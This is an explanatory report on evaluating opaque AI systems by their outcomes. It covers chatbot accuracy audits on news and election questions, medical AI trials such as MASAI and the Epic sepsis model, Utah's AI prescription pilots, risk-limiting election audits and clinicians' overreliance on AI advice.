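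The graders worked for organisations with a stake in the result, including CBC/Radio-Canada, which is suing OpenAI. But they used written definitions, and the EBU published many of the answers they objected to, so readers can judge some of the grades themselves.

The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. Between the two tests, the share of answers with a significant issue in the BBC's sample fell from 51% to 37%. Some of this improvement may have come about because the international team had to choose its questions further in advance, so fewer were about fast-moving stories, on which assistants do worse.

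When the EBU (2025) published the results, it said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures. The figures for ChatGPT are for GPT-4o.

Researchers can also test sourcing by giving a chatbot a passage from a news article and asking where it came from. Columbia University's Tow Center did this in early 2025 with 200 articles. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's search tool was completely right about 28% of them and completely wrong about 57%. An advantage of this method is that the tester already knows the correct source. But few people use chatbots this way, so the results don't show how often an ordinary news answer lacks support.

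### Conflicting results on voting questions

Early in the 2024 American election year, experts rated about half of 130 AI answers to voters' questions as inaccurate in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* study. Studies from 2026 mostly found far fewer errors, but their estimates differ.

States United, a nonprofit that works on elections, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries twice. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, it collected 402 answers from Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania and found no errors.

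Later studies were less favourable. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a June test of six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, in which 12% of English answers to ordinary voting questions were outdated or inaccurate. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark, for example, gave election day as 4 November instead of 3 November. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate in an October sample by Gardner's organisation, Innovating for the Public Good, and that 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

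| | States United, second round | de la Fuente and colleagues | Gardner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January–February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Systems | ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries | Six models | Seven platforms |
| Places | Three states | Ten states, many with recent changes or disputes | 63 close races |
| Questions | A short standard list | 15 per state, 8 of them specific to the state | Popular Google searches, word for word |
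| Outdated or inaccurate | 0% | 12% (in English) | 13.9% (voting logistics) |

Chance can't explain the gap. If 13.9% of the answers States United collected had been wrong, it should have found about 56 errors.

The results differ partly because the platforms tested were different. Gardner reports that on voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated in about one answer in three, Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten. States United tested neither Claude nor Copilot, but the rate Gardner reports for ChatGPT is still well above zero.

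The questions were probably easier in the States United study too. They covered things like when the general election is and how to register. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with new rules, court cases or past controversies, and wrote more than half of their questions about each state's own procedures. They warn that their results describe these riskier states, not the whole country.

Around 2 February, Google began replacing its written summaries for election questions with lists of links. At least 79 of the 402 answers States United collected were such lists, which made no claims about deadlines or procedures that anyone could mark as incorrect.

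Graders also defined inaccuracy differently. States United marked an answer as inaccurate if any claim in it conflicted with official websites, and recorded missing information separately. De la Fuente and colleagues counted an answer as inaccurate if it presented something conditional as automatic. Under that rule, it would be inaccurate to answer that every registered voter will get a postal ballot when only those who ask for one do, though another grader might call the answer incomplete.

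The time between February and October could have made the answers better or worse. The companies had several months to improve their models, but rules and candidates also changed, which made it easier to give an outdated answer.

Tests of harder tasks found more failures. In May, Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots contained a factual error. In October, The Washington Post had chatbots write 3,000 voter guides. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time and named the wrong district in 22% of the remaining cases. That leaves about 41% with the right district. Finding a district requires matching an address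 to a map, which is much harder than repeating the date of an election.

### Incomplete answers and official websites

States United found that answers often left out information, even in the round without errors. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list 88.9% of the time. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates, and more were still entering the race. Thania Sanchez of States United said in CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* that an answer may name only the Republican and the Democrat, so the voter thinks nobody else is running.

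De la Fuente and colleagues checked for omissions that could make someone lose their vote, such as a missing step that gets a ballot rejected. They found that 16% of the English answers were correct but incomplete or unclear. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Muse Spark. The average for all six models fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish.

An official link would let voters fill such gaps themselves. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 39.4% of its answers, and Google's written summaries mentioned it 55.6% of the time. The rates were much higher for questions about the nearest polling place (88.2% and 100%), probably because both systems lacked the voter's address and had to refer the voter to the official search tool.

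States United reports that Google's figure dropped to 0% when it switched to lists of links. This overstates the change, because the lists in private browsing sessions still contained an average of 1.6 links to state government pages. But they no longer included text recommending one of those pages, so voters had to choose among nearly ten links without being told which came from the office that runs the election.

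The researchers asked Google's AI why the format had changed. Its answer mentioned reducing errors and making AI search more profitable, and States United treats the second reason as an acknowledgement of commercial motives. This is weak evidence, because the AI may have no information about the company's decision, and its explanation is as unreliable as any other given after the fact.

Researchers can also miss useful links because of how they collect answers. De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of their six models through APIs, the software connections developers use, which may lack features that users see. Claude's app, for instance, shows a banner on election questions that sends people to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service. Researchers who tested Claude through its API would miss the banner and underestimate how helpful the app is.

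### A good-looking source and a wrong answer

The voting audits mainly sorted links by type of website. Of the 3,481 links that States United collected, 41.5% led to state or local government sites and 12.3% to Wikipedia. The research Gardner describes covered more than 1.5 million citations, 17% of them to local and regional news outlets. A link to an election office counts as a government source in these figures even if the page doesn't mention the deadline given in the answer. Someone would have to read the pages to check whether they support the answers.

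De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between the sources a model cited and how often it was right. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were similarly accurate despite very different numbers and kinds of citations, and Muse Spark's answers were wrong about equally often whether or not they cited social media.

A cited page can also support a statement and still be wrong. Wilkins writes that the false information in the Washington Post's voter guides usually came from other AI-generated websites. A chatbot that copied such a page faithfully would get a perfect score for source support. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CyberScoop that campaigns now format their material so that AI models will pick it up when they search the web. Such pages may support an answer while giving only the candidate's side.

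Voters who don't read English have fewer ways to check an AI system's answers. Gardner reports that only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were pages in Spanish. An auditor would count an English page as support, but it is little help to someone who asked in Spanish because they can't read English.

### Whether anyone uses the source

Citing a source protects readers from a wrong answer only if they open the page. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 voters that they can post their ballot on election day, and cites a county page that says it must arrive by then. If a quarter of them open the page and notice the rule, the other 750 still have the wrong information. Audits can't measure this because they record what the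 chatbot produced, not what people did with it.

These audits also can't show whether the model used the page it cited. A chatbot may write an answer from what it learned in training and then attach a page that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) found that up to 57% of citations did not reflect real use of the source, even when the source supported the statement. A developer could check for this by changing a deadline on a stored copy of the page from 5 October to 12 October and asking the chatbot for the date again. If it still answers 5 October and cites the altered page, the date came from somewhere else.

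This matters most when the rules change, because a model that relies on its memory will keep giving the old deadline after the election office has published the new one. De la Fuente and colleagues turned on web search for every model, yet 20% of DeepSeek's English answers to ordinary voting questions were based on past elections. DeepSeek may have found old pages, or may have found current ones and failed to use them. The developers would need to know which, since better search results would fix only the first problem.

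## Trials and audits that check results without explanations

People can also judge an opaque system by its results alone, as recommended by London and by Durán and Jongsma. In breast screening, a trial with more than 100,000 women now supports this approach, and a hand check of a few hundred paper ballots can confirm an election result. Judging by results works less well when companies keep their tests private, as happened with a sepsis detection model used in American hospitals, or when nobody can establish the right answer.

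### A trial of AI in breast screening

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with AI.

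In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists spot suspicious findings. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
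| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got the all-clear) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The later detection figures in the table, from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, amount to a 29% increase. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

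Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Because the whole interval was below the 20% limit, the trial shows that AI did not make interval cancers much more common. It does not show whether AI made them rarer, because the difference between about 82 women with AI and 93 without could easily be due to chance.

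This is better evidence than a test on old mammograms, because the AI's scores determined which mammograms got a second reader, and the researchers then followed the women to see what happened.

The result applies to screening in which a radiologist still looks at every image, and to one version of the software, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). The update is probably an improvement, but the evidence for that did not come from MASAI, whose final results came out almost five years after the first women joined.

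### Faster diagnoses that were no more accurate

Prof. Valmed, a language model that helps doctors with diagnosis, has been certified for sale as a medical product in the European Union since March 2025. In the ALLIANCE trial, described in MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned 82 doctors in Germany and Norway to diagnose three published cases of rheumatic disease, either with Prof. Valmed or in their usual way.

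Doctors who used the Prof. Valmed software put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for doctors without it. The software alone was also right in 33.3% of cases. It cut the average time per case from 206 seconds to 94. It may also have broadened doctors' thinking, since one of their three suggestions was right in 49.2% of cases with the software and 39.2% without it, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. Doctors who used the software were on average 57% confident in their diagnoses, far above their accuracy.

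All three diseases were rare, and only about a quarter of the doctors specialised in rheumatology, so the low scores are weak evidence about everyday practice. Other software has done better. In the randomised study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without it.

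Two trials covered by *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a systematic review, also had different results. An AI that reads electrocardiograms increased new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. A model that flags possible dementia in health records did not increase diagnoses by itself, but did when combined with a patient questionnaire. An accurate prediction helps only if someone acts on it, and a trial is the most direct way to find out whether they do.

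### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, whose health-record software runs in more than half of American hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes and can alert staff. Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

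In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model, covering about 38,500 hospital stays. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight to find one case.

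Epic replied that the threshold was low and suited a team that wanted to catch as many cases as possible. That could explain the many false alarms but not the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Singh gave a better explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had timed its onset by when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh thought Epic's analysis addressed a less useful question, not that it was wrong.

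The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later analysis of 77,000 patients, which shows how much the timing of predictions matters. The model ranked patients with sepsis above the others 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model was most accurate when it was least needed, apparently because its predictions relied on tests and drugs ordered by doctors who already suspected sepsis.

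Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021 and released it in 2022. The new model uses the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems.

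| Version | Who measured it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | University of Michigan, published 2021 | 0.63 |
| 1 | Four health systems, published 2026 | 0.65–0.84 |
| 2 | Epic | 0.83–0.86 |
| 2 | Four health systems, published 2026 | 0.82–0.92 |

This time the outside figures roughly match the company's. The new version kept most of its accuracy (0.80 to 0.90) when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. But it produced 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that followed within 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, a health system in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The study didn't test whether the alerts saved lives. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still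 using version 1.

The first version was a form of logistic regression, which people can usually read. The second adds up many decision trees and is much harder to follow, but it performed better at every site. Part of the gain probably comes from the new definition and local tuning, so the comparison can't show how much less accurate a readable model would have been if Epic had built it equally well.

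Secrecy probably delayed the discovery of version 1's faults. The Michigan researchers complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Epic answered that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and that customers could see its accuracy figures. Even without the formula, hospitals could have found the problem by comparing the scores with what happened to their patients, as the Michigan team did. But many health systems install such tools without testing them, and the independent study appeared about three years after release, when 170 customers were using the model.

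### Test results that companies don't publish

Medical devices that go through the FDA get more scrutiny than Epic's model did, but the public sees little of the evidence. Eric Wu, James Zou and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices cleared between 2015 and 2020. For 126 devices, the summaries described only tests on existing data. The summaries for 93 reported no test at more than one site, and those for 59 didn't give the number of patients. Among the rest, the median was 300 patients.

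If 30 of the 300 patients in a test have the disease and the device finds 27 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 98%. Few tests of this size could show whether a device works equally well for older women or for patients at a rural hospital.

In 2024 Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues looked for published clinical validation of 521 authorised AI devices and found none for 226 of them, or 43%. Only 22 of the 521 had been tested in a randomised trial. Also in 2024, Muralidharan and colleagues found that the summaries for just 3.6% of 692 devices reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests.

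A company may have done a test even if the public summary omits the result, because the FDA can see confidential data. But a hospital choosing between two devices usually can't see that data. The case for judging opaque devices by their results depends on buyers being able to find those results, which they can't do for many devices on the American market.

### Checking prescriptions by sample

In October 2026 Utah began a year-long pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. The AI uses photographs of the patient's face and answers about their health to choose from a list of approved topical treatments. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

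ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which supervision loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, with 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor checks a sample every week.

How large must a sample be to reveal a problem? Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases. The chance that a randomly chosen prescription is fine is 0.99, and the chance that n of them are all fine is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake, the doctor needs

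0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

or 299 prescriptions. The first 100 patients are too few, since there is a 37% chance that all their prescriptions would be fine. The second stage is large enough. If a doctor then checked 20 prescriptions a week, a fault that appeared after a software update and affected 1% of patients would take about 15 weeks to show up with the same certainty. A fault that affected one patient in 1,000 would need a sample of 2,995, or almost three years at that pace.

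The calculation assumes that the doctor recognises every mistake. A doctor who overlooks half of them would need to check 598 prescriptions instead of 299. The state would also learn only that mistakes happen, and would need more cases to estimate how often.

Two related pilots renew existing prescriptions and have similar stages. In Doctronic's pilot, a doctor checks the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and reviewers then sample about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend that pilot. Officials declined in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a doctor was still approving every renewal.

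In Legion's pilot for psychiatric drugs, the Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before checks drop to a monthly random sample. An AI whose decisions doctors would reject 3% of the time has about a 13% chance of passing the first stage by luck, but almost no chance of passing the second.

Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. That rate could be too low to pass Legion's test, although choosing a new treatment leaves more room for reasonable disagreement than renewing an old one. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of correctness, because two dermatologists may prefer different creams that both work, and a doctor and an AI can agree on a cream that doesn't work.

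### Auditing an election

Paper ballots solve this problem because the correct result can be counted from them. In 2006 the computer scientist Ron Rivest and his colleague John Wack proposed that voting systems should be software-independent, meaning that an unnoticed fault in the software can't cause an undetectable change in the result. The Nedap machines that Germany's constitutional court ruled against in 2009 didn't meet this standard, because they kept no record of the votes outside their own memory. A scanner that counts paper ballots does meet it, however complicated its software, as long as someone compares its results with the paper.

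A risk-limiting audit is a way to do this without recounting everything. Colorado ran the first statewide one in 2017. In the most efficient kind, a ballot-comparison audit, officials proceed roughly as follows:

1. They keep the ballots secure and list how many are in each box.
2. They fix the scanner's record of how it read each ballot, so that nobody can change it later.
3. They roll dice in public to produce a random number, which determines the ballots to inspect.
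4. They fetch those ballots, read them by eye and compare each with the scanner's record.
5. If the records match well enough, they stop. Otherwise they inspect more ballots, if necessary all of them, and a full hand count replaces the reported result.

The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop early and confirm a wrong winner. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the scanners report 50,000 votes for Alvarez, 48,000 for Brown and 2,000 blank ballots. The diluted margin is Alvarez's lead of 2,000 votes divided by all 100,000 ballots, or 2%.

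If Alvarez didn't win, the scanners must have overstated her lead by at least 2,000 votes. One misread ballot can account for at most two of these, if the scanner records a vote for Brown as a vote for Alvarez. So at least 1,000 ballots, or 1% of the total, must have been misread. The chance that 240 randomly chosen ballots include none of them is at most 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 9%, which is below the risk limit.

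By this calculation, 230 ballots would be enough. Officials normally use a slightly more cautious formula that also allows for discrepancies. In Mark Lindeman and Philip Stark's version for a 10% risk limit, the number of ballots needed if the audit finds no discrepancies is 4.8 divided by the diluted margin, or 4.8 / 0.02 = 240. If the audit finds one blank ballot that the scanner recorded as a vote for Alvarez, the number rises to 310. If it instead finds one vote for Brown recorded as a vote for Alvarez, the number rises to 590.

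The number of ballots to check doesn't depend on the size of the electorate. With ten million ballots and the same diluted margin, checking 240 would still be enough. A margin of 0.2% would require 2,400, even in a small town. Where scanners don't keep a record of each ballot, officials can read a random sample and see who leads, but at a 2% margin this requires more than 10,000 ballots on average.

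It is unclear whether a statistical audit would satisfy the German court, because anyone can see which candidate a ballot supports, but following the statistics takes some training. Citizens could still demand a full hand count, which requires no statistics.

An audit also can't detect errors on the paper ballots themselves. Some American voters make their choices on a touchscreen that prints the ballot for them. In 2020, researchers at the University of Michigan ran a mock election with 241 participants and altered one vote on each printout. Only 40% of participants looked over their ballot, and 6.6% told a poll worker about the error. An audit would have confirmed the altered votes because it compares the count with the printed ballots.

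### Rejected signatures

Many American states check mail ballots by comparing the signature on the envelope with one on file, and some counties use software for part of the work. If officials decide that the signatures don't match and the voter doesn't fix the problem in time, they never open the envelope. A risk-limiting audit won't find ballots that were wrongly rejected this way, because it covers only the ballots that officials accepted.

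In the 2020 general election, officials rejected about 560,000 mail ballots, 0.8% of those returned, according to the federal Election Assistance Commission. About a third were rejected because the signatures didn't match. Nobody knows how many of those voters had signed their own envelopes, and the figures don't separate decisions that began with software from those made by people alone.

People make many mistakes when they compare signatures. In a 2001 experiment by Moshe Kam and colleagues, untrained participants called 26% of genuine signatures fake, compared with 7% for professional document examiners. At a 2011 competition for signature-matching programs, the best accuracy on scanned signatures was about 98% for Dutch ones and 80% for Chinese ones. Programs have surely improved since then, but a county's voters may still sign in ways that its software handles badly.

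When forgery is rare, even a program with a low error rate can flag far more real voters than forgers. If 10 of 100,000 envelopes have forged signatures, a program that wrongly flags 1% of genuine signatures will flag about 1,000 real voters and at most 10 forgers.

Washington's state auditor reported in 2022 that counties had rejected Black voters' ballots at four times the rate of white voters' in the 2020 election. They also rejected young voters' ballots at a higher rate. The auditor reviewed a sample of envelopes and found no evidence of bias in the decisions. Reviewers who look at the same two signatures can check whether officials applied the standard consistently, but they can't tell whether the voter's handwriting had changed.

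Companies publish little about how often their signature-checking software is wrong on real ballot envelopes. Some details from Clark County, Nevada, became public in 2020 because Republicans sued over its use of a machine called Agilis. The machine accepted about 30% of signatures automatically, at a match setting the county had chosen, and staff checked the rest. The judge found no evidence that it let through more forgeries than people did. The case was about wrongly accepted signatures, so it provided little information about wrong rejections.

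California lets software accept a signature but not reject one without a human check. This limits wrongful rejections, although reviewers know that the software has already flagged the signature, which may influence their decision. Voters can also get a chance to confirm their signatures, and their replies give a rough idea of the error rate. If officials contact 1,000 voters whose signatures were flagged and 600 confirm that they signed, at least 60% of the flags were wrong. The other 400 signatures may be forged, or the voters may have been away or not understood the letter. A notice that identifies the problem and explains how to fix it would help these voters more than any accuracy figure.

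### Right answers, enough cases and time

Outcome checks depend on how anyone establishes the right answer, and on how soon.

| System | What counts as the right answer | When it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot scanner | The mark on the paper | Immediately |
| Acne prescriptions | A reviewing doctor's opinion | Within days or weeks, if sampled |
| Sepsis model | Organ damage, plus a doctor's orders for tests and antibiotics | Hours or days later |
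| AI in breast screening | A cancer diagnosis | Up to two years later |
| Signature matching | The voter's own word | Only if the voter replies |

The sepsis entry is partly circular because Wong and colleagues' definition counts a patient as a case only if a doctor suspected or treated sepsis. Missing any other patient with sepsis therefore couldn't lower the score of either version of the model.

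A large trial can still miss harm to a small group. Suppose one woman in 1,000 has an unusual kind of breast tissue that leads the AI to underrate her cancer. MASAI's AI group would have included about 53 such women. Even if their rate of interval cancers were ten times the average, the expected number of cases among them would be less than one, and nobody would notice. Someone who could read the model might find the fault, as the pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule.

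If a woman develops cancer a year after a low AI score, she can learn from the trial that the method finds more cancers than two radiologists do. But someone has to look at her mammogram again to find out whether her tumour was already visible.

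## Experiments and surveys with doctors, patients and the public

Explanations have helped doctors use correct AI advice in several experiments, but they have rarely stopped doctors from following wrong advice. Members of the public make similar mistakes with chatbots, although links to sources seem to help. People generally want explanations from AI systems, but many would choose accuracy over an explanation when someone's health is at stake.

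People can misuse an AI system's advice by following it when it is wrong (overreliance) or rejecting it when it is right (underreliance). A useful explanation would reduce one of these errors without making the other much worse.

### Doctors who get wrong advice

In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published a test with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They had no AI help with two cases. For six others they saw a model's predictions, and in three of those six the researchers had deliberately biased the model. About half of the participants also saw heat maps explaining the predictions.

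| Predictions shown | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heat maps recovered about two of those points. That gain was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heat maps may have reversed more than half of the loss or none of it.

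The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that these heat maps showed the biased models responding to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians therefore had a fair chance to notice the bias, but on average they got little or no benefit from the heat maps. The FDA's exemption for software whose basis doctors can independently review depends on doctors noticing such problems.

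Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

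Training doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan after a 20-hour AI course that taught them, among other things, to judge what a chatbot tells them. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors were given accurate suggestions throughout, and the other half were given suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of the doctors looked at the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician.

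Doctors given some flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given accurate advice. If the errors affected only the three cases where they were planted, the raw gap on those cases was about 23 points, twice the overall gap. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course and had access to AI, so the trial can't show how much the course helped or whether flawed advice was worse than none.

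*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited a muscle test result that was not in the case notes. A doctor could have caught this by checking the notes for the test.

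### Drug doses in intensive care

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) studied treatment instead of diagnosis. In it, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw some patients with no advice, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI's suggested doses, and some with the AI's doses and a list of the factors that most influenced those doses.

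The AI's suggestion alone shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour, compared with what doctors prescribed for the same patients without advice. With an explanation added, the shift was 85 ml an hour. The shift for the other drug was the same in both cases. So the suggestions influenced the doctors, but the explanation didn't increase that influence. Experts don't agree on the right doses for sepsis, so it is unknown whether the prescriptions got better or worse.

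Some of the doctors said that the listed factors made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues see a dilemma, because an AI may be useful for finding patterns that doctors miss, but doctors who judge explanations by their physiological plausibility will probably reject those patterns.

Later experiments used a mannequin, a simulated ward and an actor playing the nurse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors changed their prescription in 46% of 228 trials after seeing the AI's advice, some of which was deliberately unsafe. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, 19 doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, which suggests they sensed something was wrong, but they didn't spend noticeably more time on the explanations.

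### Explanations that improved diagnoses

Other experiments had better results, mostly in tasks where a doctor has to find something in an image. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw heat maps with the AI's predictions had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw the predictions alone. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of X-rays with a lesion that radiologists caught and the share without one that they cleared. Both groups caught 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The radiologists with heat maps must have cleared about 77% of the X-rays without a lesion, compared with about 68% for the others.

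In a larger experiment, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*) had 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees check 50 head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. The participants read the scans three times: without AI, with its predictions, and with predictions plus marks on the scan. The marks reduced underreliance, meaning the rejection of correct advice, and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that did show a bleed. Underreliance did more damage in this trial than accepting wrong advice, which is plausible because the AI was right in 80% of cases.

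The trial has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*, and *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84. A reader who diagnosed 80% of scans correctly alone would then diagnose about 88% correctly. But the 1.84 comes from comparing correct advice with marks to no AI, so it combines the benefit of the prediction with that of the marks and leaves out cases in which both were wrong.

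The type of explanation also matters. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues gave 220 doctors chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw a local explanation, which marked the important part of the image. Others saw a global one, which compared the X-ray with typical examples from past cases.

| | Doctors' accuracy with local explanations | Doctors' accuracy with global explanations |
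|---|---|---|
| AI advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Local explanations helped doctors use correct advice but did not help them spot wrong advice. They could still be the better choice overall, because if the AI were right 90% of the time and doctors behaved as they did in this study, doctors would be right about 86% of the time with local explanations and 79% with global ones. But patients would be no safer when the AI was wrong. Doctors also decided faster with local explanations, whether or not the AI was right.

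Heat maps help less with tasks that involve more than finding something. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the AI's predictions. Adding heat maps raised it only to 88.5%, a further gain that could easily be chance. The AI alone was about 88% accurate, so the surgeons' improvement mostly brought them up to its level.

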